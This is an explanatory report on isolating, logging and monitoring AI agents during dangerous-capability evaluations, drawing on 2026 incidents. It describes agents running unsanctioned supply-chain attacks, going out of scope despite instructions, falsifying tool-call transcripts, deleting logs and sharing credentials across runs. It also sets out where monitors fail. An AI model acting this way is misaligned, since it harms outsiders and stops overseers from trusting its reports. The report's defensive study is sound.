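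Evaluators can match the isolation to the test by asking what the agent could do along each of AISI's three axes (tooling, host and network). An agent that only searches a set of documents may not need to run code, so the evaluator can remove the terminal. If the test involves running ordinary code, a container with no outside connection may be enough. An agent that attacks a cyber range has the instructions and tools to attack its surroundings, which justifies virtual machines and a closed network.

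The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo Research have adopted AISI's sandboxing tools with AISI's help. But when AISI released the tools, it was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that deliberately attack their sandboxes. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so evaluators using the tools should check that the settings suit the model under test.

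### Support services are part of the attack surface

The package mirror belongs in the threat model because a fault in it can open a closed range to the internet, as happened at OpenAI. Evaluators often treat it as supporting infrastructure and draw it at the edge of the diagram.

The mirror can also connect runs to each other. Lu gives the example of an agent that uses an ordinary command to upload a message to a shared package service. Checking only whether the agent may use the command would miss the harm, which comes from other agents reading the message. Lu suggests that several supervisors, human or AI, assess such an action from different angles, with one considering its effects on other agents. This takes time and computing power, and the supervisors may all miss the same thing. Where agents don't need to upload anything, the separate read-only mirrors from the threat table avoid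 the problem without anyone having to judge messages.

A support service needs its own row in the threat table if the agent can get data into it and that data, or a command based on it, can go anywhere else. This applies to every support service, including the scorer, the log collector and the server that looks up website names. Agents that help run the test need the same scrutiny. Lu points out that an agent's role doesn't make it trustworthy, so an AI assistant that prepares tasks should have no more power over the outer boundary than the agent under test.

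### What a closed network leaves out

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents in the July test had internet access because a real attacker would have it. An attacker can download a tool, read about a newly discovered weakness, or rent another computer. Without these options, a model may fail a task it could complete for a criminal, and the evaluator would underestimate the danger.

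The Zero Energy results show that a closed test can still reveal a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. Internet access could hardly have raised the two newer models' success rates, although it might have made them faster.

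Evaluators could begin every test with the network closed, and consider more access only if the model fails a task and knowing whether it could succeed with that access would change a decision. A success in a closed range already shows that the model has the ability, whereas a failure may be due to the missing internet connection.

Zero Energy also left out much that a real network contains. Its machines ran automated protection, but it had no real users and no security team watching or responding. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations depend on cloud services to check who is logging in. Giving the agent internet access would have fixed few of these gaps, because a test's realism often depends on what the evaluator has built.

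There are four main alternatives to open access, all of which cost something.

| Alternative | What the agent gets | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Copied services | A private copy of something real, such as a code-sharing site | Staff have to install it, fill it with believable material and keep it up to date; the owners of many commercial services don't offer copies |
| Simulated internet | Invented websites, accounts and people, some of them played by other AI models | The most building work; gaps and odd behaviour may show the agent that it is in a simulation |
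| Recorded pages | Saved copies of real web pages, which it can read but not change | Pages go out of date, searches fail for anything nobody saved, and the agent can't log in or post |
| Approved destinations | A few real websites, through the gateway | Staff have to vet each site and watch the traffic; anything the agent can change on a listed site may affect real people |

The fourth option deserves the most caution, even though it takes the least work to build, because it exposes outsiders by design, while the first three expose them only if the outer boundary fails. The technology writer Ava Callegari recommends working through such options in stages, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*. Tests would begin with simulated networks, copied services and invented targets. Authorised destinations and decoy data would come next, and access to outside systems would be an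 exception.

Recorded pages are probably the most underrated of the four. An agent that needs a manual or a description of a known weakness mostly has to read, whereas the harm in AISI's and Anthropic's incidents came from what agents sent. Recordings can't replace a live service the agent has to interact with, such as a site where it would register an account, so the evaluator needs a copy or simulation of that service.

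### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

AISI used simulations to study the kind of attack that had gone wrong in July. On 28 September 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, about tests it had run before OpenAI released the model. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people install.

The agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a typical sequence. AISI gave the agent a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. The agent then proposed attacking a target that the test didn't cover, wrote malicious code for a piece of third-party software, and used invented identities to win the trust of a simulated reviewer, who accepted the code.

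GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, so that result is the least certain of the three.

The press reports don't give the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages is 48, with Astra completing 14 attacks and Sol completing 3. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. The difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, but both rates would be imprecise.

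Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would attack a stranger in ordinary use. The agent started with evidence that legitimate approaches had failed, a condition that also preceded several of the summer's incidents, and the usual filters were off. The rate also depends on both willingness and skill, since a weaker model could try the same attack and fail. Differences in skill may explain part of the gap between Astra and Sol, but probably not all of it, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models.

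Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. Astra's response was a finding about the model in the simulation, but sending such a reply in a test with real access would be a fault in the harness. The harness should automatically refuse requests to go out of scope, or pause the run until a person answers.

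Because the victims were invented, AISI could let an attack succeed, then change the instructions and try again, whereas in July it had to stop its runs. It could also compare different models in similar situations, which would have exposed more people to attacks on the live internet.

The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of the misbehaviour first. AISI says information from past incidents helped it to assess the model, and believes it can scale the approach up substantially. But it says that finding kinds of failure that earlier models never showed remains an open problem. A simulated internet contains only the websites and people its builders included, so a test can't show what the agent would have done with others.

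### What if the agent suspects a simulation?

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. The agent may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently because of them, but the direction of the effect on the rate is unclear. The rate is too high if the agent attacked because it thought nobody real would suffer, and too low if it held back because it suspected it was being tested. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* offers a little evidence for the first possibility, since Astra gave the harmlessness of the action as one of its reasons for going out of scope. But Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that such reasons shouldn't be taken at face value.

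This uncertainty is likely to grow. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He infers that future versions will always be aware of a test unless OpenAI changes course, which goes further than the quoted finding. He also says that GPT-6 Astra's awareness was sometimes not verbalized. If so, an evaluator can't rule it out by searching transcripts for the word "simulation".

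Whether an agent believes its surroundings are fake matters less for containment. An agent that attacks freely because of that belief is still dangerous if it is wrong, as happened when agents in Irregular's tests attacked real companies. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

### Why instructions and training can't be the boundary

In the Astra test, AISI tried a written boundary by changing the prompt to limit the scope to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target in the simulated internet. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, on the grounds that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

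Even a rare out-of-scope attack can become likely when an evaluator runs the same test many times. If a well-written prompt cut the rate to 1% per run, the chance of at least one such attack over the 200 runs in the sample set-up record would still be about 87%, assuming the runs were independent. A closed network would block the attack in all 200 runs, provided that it really is closed.

Training might eventually work better than a prompt, and OpenAI had evidence that it already had. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's test, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results can be correct because the tests measured different things, but an evaluator who had seen only OpenAI's result for Astra might have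 thought it safe to leave a connection open.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing the underlying problem. It notes that in a test based on ExploitGym, the failure rate fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra, but in realistic work environments it fell only two- or threefold. This pattern fits the criticism but doesn't prove it, because some settings encourage misbehaviour more than others, and a threefold improvement in realistic work is still worth having. The results do show that a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Restraint measured in the finished product may also be missing from the early checkpoints and helpful-only versions that evaluators test.

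OpenAI also supplements training with other safeguards. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stricter isolation for Astra and similar models inside the company, and monitoring of everything they do.

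## What should be recorded, and can the records be trusted?

The limits on an agent's access can fail without anyone noticing, so the evaluator needs records of what the agent did. Repeating the run is a poor substitute. A NIST workshop in May 2026 found that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce (summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*).

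### Five layers of evidence

Each layer in the table captures events that others miss. The first four come from the US agencies' guide, as summarised by National Law Review. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive identified the fifth as missing. In the table, "host" means the machines that run the agent's commands.

| Layer | What its records capture | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, outputs, written reasoning, number of calls to the model | What a command did once it ran; motives that the reasoning leaves out |
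| Harness | Tool calls, including rejected ones; the results that came back; the score | Anything a program does after returning its result |
| Host | Programs started, files read or changed, changes in privileges | The purpose of an action; activity on other machines |
| Network | Destinations, times, amounts of data, refused connections | The contents of encrypted traffic; anything that stays on one machine |
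| Identity and access | Credentials issued and used, permissions granted, accounts created | Who or what was holding the credential |

Security teams have the least experience with the model layer. The NIST workshop made records of a model's reasoning a priority because ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may not capture a prompt injection or a change in the model's behaviour. Even a count of calls is useful. If the developer's server answered 5,212 calls made with a run's key but the harness recorded only 5,200, something made twelve calls outside the harness.

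The harness should log the tool calls it rejects, which the agencies include in the evidence they want operators to preserve. An agent that made forty refused requests before one succeeded was probably looking for a gap in the restrictions, and a log of only successful calls would not show this.

Host records need to cover programs as well as commands, because one command can start a program that starts several others and keeps running after the command has finished. *Tether* (2026) presents a system that enforces rules on agents and tracks the tree of running programs, the origins of files, and network calls. Conventional security guidance also prioritises host records. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* loosely ranks the logs to send to a central analysis platform (a SIEM), and puts those from security software on individual computers first.

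The identity layer starts with a list of every account and credential that a program can use. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, told the NIST workshop that organisations should draw up this list before an incident. His examples include API keys, service accounts, and tokens that let one service act for another. In the range with the package mirror, the list would include the account the harness uses to start virtual machines. That account is easy to forget because no agent is supposed to see it.

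### One upload, five entries

Suppose an evaluator builds a second range, where the gateway lets agents download files from one real code-sharing site. The rules forbid uploads, but the gateway checks only the destination, not whether data is going out. In run 137, the agent uploads something. All the details below are invented.

| Layer | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 14:03:07.1 | Run 137, call 52: asks to run an upload command; the reasoning mentions saving some notes |
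| Harness | 14:03:07.3 | Run 137, call 52: command passed to the sandbox; the result reports 4 kilobytes sent |
| Host | 14:03:07.6 | Run 137: the upload program read two files, of 4 kilobytes and 2.3 megabytes |
| Network | 14:03:07.9 | Run 137: 2.3 megabytes sent to the code-sharing site |
| Identity and access | 14:03:08.2 | The site's own log: upload from the gateway's address, using a token the evaluator never issued |

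Someone who read only the transcript would conclude that the agent had broken a rule to save a short note. The host and network entries show that far more data than that left the range, and the site's log shows that the agent had a credential from somewhere else. The evaluator would have to ask the site for its log.

The first four entries are easy to match because they share a run identifier. The environment has to attach this identifier itself, since an agent that can write its own identifier could use another run's. One way to do this is to give each run its own virtual machine and have the gateway add the identifier based on which machine the traffic came from. The harness can also number the tool calls, which links an output to the command it produced.

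The code-sharing site has no record of which requests came from run 137, so its entry has to be matched by address, time and size. If ten runs each make one request a second to the site, and the site's clock may be off by up to 30 seconds either way, about 600 requests could match on time. If the clocks agree to within a tenth of a second, only about two could.

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to put accurate times on their logs and synchronise their clocks to a traceable source. Agencies must also log who performed an operation, where network traffic came from and went, which data somebody accessed or changed, and any change in privileges. The memorandum doesn't bind private evaluators, but its list of what to log suits them well.

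The investigators of the Hugging Face attack lacked some of these details. METR received transcripts with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the team that it could not feasibly reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR and Redwood had to estimate the times before they could put events in order. A harness can easily avoid this problem by recording the time of every tool call.

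### The falsified transcripts

The same investigation showed that a complete, well-timed transcript can still be wrong. METR and Redwood found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or about 7%.

This is not a rate for agents in general, because OpenAI did not choose the transcripts at random. It selected 1,196 of them by searching for contact with the agents' main message board. The rest came from an earlier, overlapping set of about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Agents on the board shared falsification methods. Those methods were probably rarer among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, most of which never found the board.

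However, 96 is a minimum. The cases the investigators found were easy to recognise. In one, the recorded output did not match what the recorded command should have produced, and the agent then wrote in its reasoning that the test had worked. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they acknowledge that they might have missed a more careful agent.

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because investigators rely on the same transcripts. Some agents also tried to delete logs inside their own containers, although others correctly worked out that these were not the main record. METR detected no case where an agent changed the main record afterwards, which is modest evidence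 for keeping it outside the sandbox.

The harness records the model's requests in the transcript directly, but its record of what happened depends on results from the sandbox, where the agent may control the machine. An evaluator should therefore treat an agent's account of its own actions, its final report and its written reasoning as claims, and check them against records the agent can't write to.

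METR and Redwood did a check of this kind by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also found that most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because containers had been reset.

However, agents had access to the message board, which was part of the package repository, and they gained administrator rights over the repository towards the end of the period under review. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. It thinks it unlikely that they altered the record much, but can't rule this out. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks in a readiness checklist whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its evidence, or could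 say only that it had found no sign of tampering. METR could not prove that the message board was unaltered, and could say only that it had seen no successful tampering.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

The first protection is to collect the records outside the sandbox. This is simple for the model, harness and network layers, because the evaluator can run the harness and gateway on other machines. The host layer is harder because recording software usually runs on the machine it monitors. An agent attacking a cyber range may gain administrator access to that machine as a legitimate part of the test, and could then switch the software off.

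The evaluator can instead observe a virtual machine from the host computer that runs it, or from separate hardware. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes a product that runs on a network card with its own processor and reads the host's memory from there. NVIDIA claims that attackers can't see the product even if they have compromised the host. According to the guide, NVIDIA has tested it with only one type of virtual machine software.

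Records then have to reach storage without giving the agent a route back. A one-way transfer lets data move only from the test environment to the log store. Some organisations use hardware that can physically send in only one direction. A cheaper option is an account that can add records but not read, change or delete them. An agent that takes over the sender can still submit false entries, but it can't alter earlier ones. With strictly one-way hardware, the store can't send a request for a lost record, so the sender should number its entries to make any gaps visible.

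The log store should be append-only, meaning new entries can be added but old ones cannot be changed or deleted until a set date. Its administrators should use different accounts from those that control the range. Otherwise, an agent that takes over the range's administrator account could change the storage settings too.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

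hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the contents of entry i, and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy version. In it, m is the number of bytes sent, and H(h, m) is the remainder after dividing 31h + m by 997, starting with h = 0. The last column below shows what happens if someone changes the second entry from 48,210 bytes to 210.

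| Entry | Bytes sent | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 48,210 (changed to 210) | 274 | 130 |
| 3 | 305 | 823 | 347 |

The third hash changes even though nobody edited the third entry. An investigator who recalculates the chain and gets 347 instead of 823 knows that something earlier in the log has changed. Edits are easy to hide with the toy function, since adding 997 bytes to an entry leaves its hash the same, but finding an edit that leaves a SHA-256 hash the same is not feasible in practice.

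An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the evaluator should send the latest hash every minute or so to someone else, such as the model's developer. If anyone later rewrites or removes earlier entries, the log will no longer match the hash that was sent. Like the published hash of a set-up record, the chain doesn't show that the entries are accurate, so it would not have exposed the falsified tool calls at OpenAI.

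The last protection is an alarm that goes off when a log source stops reporting. An agent that can't alter a log may still be able to stop new entries from reaching it, and an ordinary fault can do the same. Each source can send a short signal every ten seconds, and the log store can raise an alarm after three are missing. If the host records stop while the gateway still sees traffic from that machine, the machine is running unobserved, which is more worrying than a crash. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. For a high-risk test, the evaluator should probably pause the run whenever a log source goes silent.

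### How long to keep them

CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture in August 2026, mainly for US civilian agencies, although it encourages other organisations to use it as a benchmark. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA considers deciding which data should be searchable, retrievable or immutable one of the most important storage decisions. Under OMB's definitions, searchable data is ready for immediate use, so a team can run a new search or alarm rule over it straight away, while retrievable data needs at least one more step first, such as copying it out of an archive. Immutable data is evidence, which the organisation protects from any change.

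A record can be both searchable and immutable. An evaluator might keep everything searchable at first, then move older records to an archive. From the beginning, it should also keep an immutable copy of the transcripts, the gateway log and the credential log.

The federal baseline is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for one year. OMB's memorandum sets six months as the minimum searchable period, but its scale for measuring agencies' progress requires only three months at the "Advanced" level, which agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA's publication. The scale requires six months only at the level above that. An evaluator who adopts the federal rule should use the six-month figure.

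The cases from 2026 suggest that shorter retention periods are risky. The Mitiga executive points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. By his account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents had breached a system there, which would leave six days to save the evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then 90-day logs of the breaches would have been deleted. Anthropic's January incident took even longer to surface, but under the federal baseline its records would still have been in the archive. A year is enough for all of these cases, but nobody knows how long the undiscovered ones have lasted.

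Keeping everything indefinitely also causes problems. OMB withdrew its 2021 logging rule because most agencies had found it neither practical nor cost-effective to retain vast amounts of data without a clear use. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed an August 2023 deadline under that rule. The agencies' difficulties with incident response included staff shortages and technical problems with logging.

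CISA also warns against storing logs permanently only in the analysis platform. Such platforms often shorten or reformat incoming entries, and may discard details that an investigator later needs. Swish Data's *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, a supplier's summary, adds that agencies should collect records as close to the original source as practical and track where each one came from. For an evaluator, this means saving the raw transcript before any program changes it.

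CISA treats the output of AI tools as derived data, and wants agencies to keep it linked to the original records. If a model summarises run 137 as "agent saved its notes", the summary should link to the transcript and gateway entries, and include the model's version. METR and Redwood's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis show why a summary can't replace the transcript.

### How much space they need

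The sample set-up record allows for 200 runs of up to 12 hours and 20 million tokens each. A rough estimate of the space they need is

S = R × (4T + D × Σ eᵢbᵢ)

where R is the number of runs, T is the tokens per run at about 4 bytes each, and D is the length of a run in seconds. For each of the other layers, e is the number of events per second and b is the number of bytes per event. The table assumes 500 bytes per event, and the event rates are guesses that an evaluator should replace with measurements from a pilot.

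| Records | Assumption | One run | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript (model and harness) | 20 million tokens | 80 MB | 16 GB |
| Host | 50 events a second | 1,080 MB | 216 GB |
| Network | 5 events a second | 108 MB | 22 GB |
| Identity and access | 1 event every 20 seconds | 1 MB | 0.2 GB |
| Total | | about 1.27 GB | about 254 GB |

An evaluator who ran a batch like this every week would produce about 13 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard disk. Under the federal baseline, roughly half would be searchable at any time and the rest would be archived. A second copy would double the total. Compression would reduce it, since log text tends to be repetitive.

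Transcripts are the records people most often ask for, and they make up only about 6% of the estimated storage, so there is little reason to shorten them to save space. Filtering host events, which make up 85%, would save the most, but any filter may discard an important event. The estimate leaves out the full contents of network traffic. If traffic averaged one megabit a second, saving it would add 5.4 GB per run, over four times as much as everything else combined. Evaluators could reasonably save the contents only for connections that leave the range.

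Storage is a more serious cost for a large developer. Anthropic's search for incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts, which would take up about 481 terabytes even if we assume an average of one megabyte each.

### What the records can give away

A detailed log of a dangerous-capability test is itself dangerous because it may contain working attack code, answers to tests still in use, live credentials and the reasoning of an unreleased model. To protect that reasoning, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to thirty verbatim excerpts in their public report. After an incident, a log may also contain outsiders' personal data, for example if an agent copied a customer database and printed some of the rows.

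MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop recognised a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigations and protecting the sensitive information in them. One solution is to keep the original records encrypted in immutable storage and give most staff a copy from which a program has removed secrets and personal data. The program can replace each credential with its own code, using the same code every time that credential appears, so reviewers can see that two runs used the same key without seeing the key.

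OMB's top level for log management is a reasonable standard for the originals. It gives staff access only when they need it and requires two approvals to retire old logs. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile, before an incident, the US agencies' recommendations on preserving evidence with their own privacy duties and deletion schedules. For example, an evaluator may have to delete an outsider's data while keeping the rest of the log. If the hash chain uses a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself, the evaluator can delete the contents and keep the hash without breaking the chain. Each entry should include random text before hashing, because otherwise someone could recover a short item, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility.

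Official guidance on logging does not yet fully cover AI agents. NIST published its guide to log management in September 2006 and a draft revision in October 2023. According to NIST's *Log Management*, the revision covers only planning, not how to install logging systems or use the data. After the May workshop, NIST said it might update the guide or add material on events in a model's life cycle, the origins of data, and forensic evidence, but it has set no deadlines. Evaluators can adopt the federal retention periods now, but they will have to write their own rules for storing a model's reasoning.

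## How can thousands of runs be watched at once?

Nobody can read everything that a large evaluation produces. If all 200 runs in the sample set-up record used their full budgets, they would generate 4 billion tokens, or roughly 3 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about a hundred years to finish. Evaluators therefore use monitors in sequence, with cheap ones checking everything and expensive ones checking what looks suspicious. Charnock and colleagues report that AI developers often monitor their internal agents this way, because running the most capable monitors on all activity is very costly.

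### Five stages

The table describes a pipeline for an evaluation environment. The speeds and costs are rough estimates.

| Stage | Input | Speed | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules at the network and host | Single connections, commands, file accesses and uses of credentials | Milliseconds, before the action takes effect | Almost nothing per action | Misses harmful use of something the rules permit |
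| Statistical checks | Totals over minutes or hours, compared with normal runs | Minutes | Low, once there are normal runs to compare with | Flags unusual but harmless activity; misses slow misbehaviour |
| Model-based review | Proposed actions, tool calls, results, written reasoning | Seconds for an action, minutes or hours for a transcript | From under a cent for an action to hundreds of dollars for a long run | Misreads the context; reports things that aren't there |
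| Human review | Flagged activity and the records around it | Minutes to hours | The highest per item | Comes too late; dismisses a real alarm |
| Later searches | All stored records | Days to months after the run | Depends on the number of transcripts | Finds harm only after it has happened |

A fixed rule needs no judgement when it runs, so it can stop an action before the action takes effect. For example, the gateway refuses to connect to an unlisted address. Another kind of rule raises an alarm on any contact with a canary, which is a planted file, credential or address with no legitimate use. National Law Review reports that the US agencies recommend canaries to catch agents that have escaped their intended boundaries. Rules fail when the harm comes through something they permit, such as a message left for another agent on an approved site.

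Statistical checks can catch some of what the rules allow. In the range where run 137 uploaded 2.3 megabytes, a normal run might send less than 100 kilobytes an hour, so the upload would stand out even though the gateway permitted the destination. The threshold is difficult to choose. If the evaluator sets it at a level that normal runs exceed in one hour out of 1,000, a batch of 200 12-hour runs, or 2,400 hours, would produce two or three false alarms. If the evaluator tracks 20 such quantities, the batch would produce about 48.

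The runs used for comparison must also be free of misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May, so the message board would have looked normal against a baseline from that period. The security executive writing in TechRadar recommends building a separate baseline for each agent identity, using logs from the system the agent acts on, and raising an alert at any deviation. That requires each run to have its own credential, but OpenAI's agents shared one for the package repository.

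A language model can assess things that can't be counted, such as whether an agent has realised that its target is a real company. It can check a single action before the harness runs it, or read the transcript as the run proceeds. The cost depends heavily on how much it rereads. If a model costs $1 per million tokens read, one pass over a 20-million-token transcript costs $20. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript so far every ten minutes during a 12-hour run would read about 730 million tokens and cost $730. Reading only the new part each time brings the cost back to $20, but the monitor may miss connections to earlier parts. A sensible compromise is to give it the new part with a short summary of the rest.

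Close investigation costs more. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 in model fees on the AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face attack, or about $300 for each of the 1,300 or so transcripts, although the analysis also covered the message board.

Models also make errors that a rule never would. According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, METR and other organisations, they sometimes start doing the agent's task instead of assessing it. They may also refuse to analyse a transcript, struggle with long inputs, or claim to have found something that is clearly not there. The guide recommends marking where the transcript begins and ends, splitting long transcripts into parts, and making the model cite the lines that support its finding. A reviewer can then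 check a citation in seconds.

Human reviewers see only a tiny share of the activity, and what they see depends on the earlier stages. Charnock and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. A later filter may discard something an earlier monitor correctly flagged, or the flag may arrive after the harm is done, because much monitoring takes place some time after the activity. A third kind of failure occurred in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert in time but judged that the run could continue.

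These stages cannot catch activity that never enters the pipeline. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic, but Charnock and colleagues note that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. A small unmonitored share can still contain the most dangerous runs, so evaluators should check coverage by type of activity as well as in total.

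### Why most alarms are false

When out-of-scope actions are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose agents take 200,000 actions a day, of which 20 are out of scope. The first stage catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

0.95 × 20 = 19 true alarms

0.01 × 199,980 ≈ 2,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take about 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

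Suppose a second stage rechecks these alarms, keeping 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 17 true alarms and 100 false ones. Review takes about 10 hours, and roughly one alarm in seven is true. But the pipeline misses about three out-of-scope actions a day, one at the first stage and two at the second.

Effort is better spent on reducing the first stage's false alarms than on raising its catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would add less than one true alarm a day. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove 1,000 false ones, and the second stage could then be less strict.

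#### If both stages make the same mistakes

How much time the second stage saves depends on how much its mistakes differ from the first stage's. Suppose the evaluator tested the second stage on ordinary activity and found that it wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, or about 10,000 a day. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first stage's, it would also flag about 100 of the first stage's 2,000 false alarms. If the same things look suspicious to both stages, it could flag all 2,000 and save no time, even though its measured rate would still be 5%.

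Shared mistakes have a different effect if the evaluator lets either stage raise an alarm alone instead of requiring both to agree. The table assumes each stage has the same accuracy as before, measured over all 200,000 actions.

| Arrangement | Mistakes | Out-of-scope actions caught | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages must flag the action | Unrelated | 17 | 100 | 10 hours |
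| Both stages must flag the action | As similar as possible | 18 | 2,000 | 168 hours |
| Either stage can flag the action | Unrelated | 20 | 11,900 | 993 hours |
| Either stage can flag the action | As similar as possible | 19 | 10,000 | 835 hours |

When both stages must agree to raise an alarm, similar mistakes slightly increase the number of actions caught, because the two stages' misses overlap. But their false alarms overlap too, so requiring agreement removes fewer of them. The missed actions will also tend to be of the same kind every day, so an agent that finds such a gap can keep using it. When either stage can raise the alarm, similar mistakes remove the benefit of having a second stage to catch what the first missed.

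Two language models given similar instructions and the same transcript are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Dubois and colleagues also warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs, or those of similar models, when they grade. National Law Review reports that the US agencies recommend using models from outside the family of the model involved to check facts after an incident. That is good advice for routine monitoring too. Using different evidence probably helps more, because comparing the transcript with the gateway's log might reveal a falsified tool call that a second model couldn't detect from the transcript alone.

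### Finding patterns across runs

The calculation treats each action separately, but out-of-scope actions tend to come in groups, as they did in AISI's July test. The evaluator needs to catch only one of them to stop the run. If an agent takes ten out-of-scope actions and a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one, provided its misses are independent.

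Sometimes no single action is enough for the monitor to flag. In the invented example below, runs on a range share a server where they can store copies of installed packages.

| Time | Run | Action | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 12 | Saves a 3-kilobyte text file on the shared server | Agents often save files there |
| 10:19 | 31 | Opens the file | Agents often look for packages there |
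| 10:21 | 31 | Logs in to a simulated computer with account A | The test is about getting into computers |
| 10:40 | 44 | Opens the file | As for run 31 |
| 10:43 | 44 | Logs in to the same computer with account A | As for run 31 |

A reviewer who reads run 31 alone sees an agent that opened a file and made progress. Grouping events by file shows that three supposedly separate runs touched the same file. Grouping them by account shows that two of those runs used a login the evaluator had not given them, each within three minutes of opening the file. Run 12 probably left a password in the file for the other two.

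The evidence isn't conclusive, because account A may be a weakness that any good agent would find. The evaluator can check how many runs used the account but had never opened the file. If 20 out of 40 did, the file may be a coincidence. If none did, the runs are almost certainly sharing information, and their scores are no longer independent.

Evaluators can index the records of all runs by file, account and destination, then look for entries shared by an unexpected set of runs. Comparing every pair of runs is impractical, since even 200 runs form 19,900 pairs. An entry shared by three runs out of 200 is usually more informative than one shared by all of them. But OpenAI's agents used a repository that all of them were supposed to contact, so the index has to include the individual files on a shared service as well as the service itself.

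A similar method has worked on a run where agents were meant to cooperate. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from AISI and the company Meridian Labs for analysing long runs. The researchers used it to examine an AI research project in which one agent delegated work to many others. They wrote a scanner (a program or model that searches transcripts for a pattern) to find links where one agent read a file that another had written to earlier. It found 922 such links among 131 separately logged conversations and tasks, and 346 of them connected two delegated agents.

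In an evaluation where runs should be separate, any link between them would deserve attention. A low count would be weak reassurance, though, because the scanner did not capture direct messages or every command that touches a file. The researchers also could not establish the purpose of 558 of the 922 links. A link shows only that one agent opened what another had written, so checking whether it used the contents means looking at what it did next.

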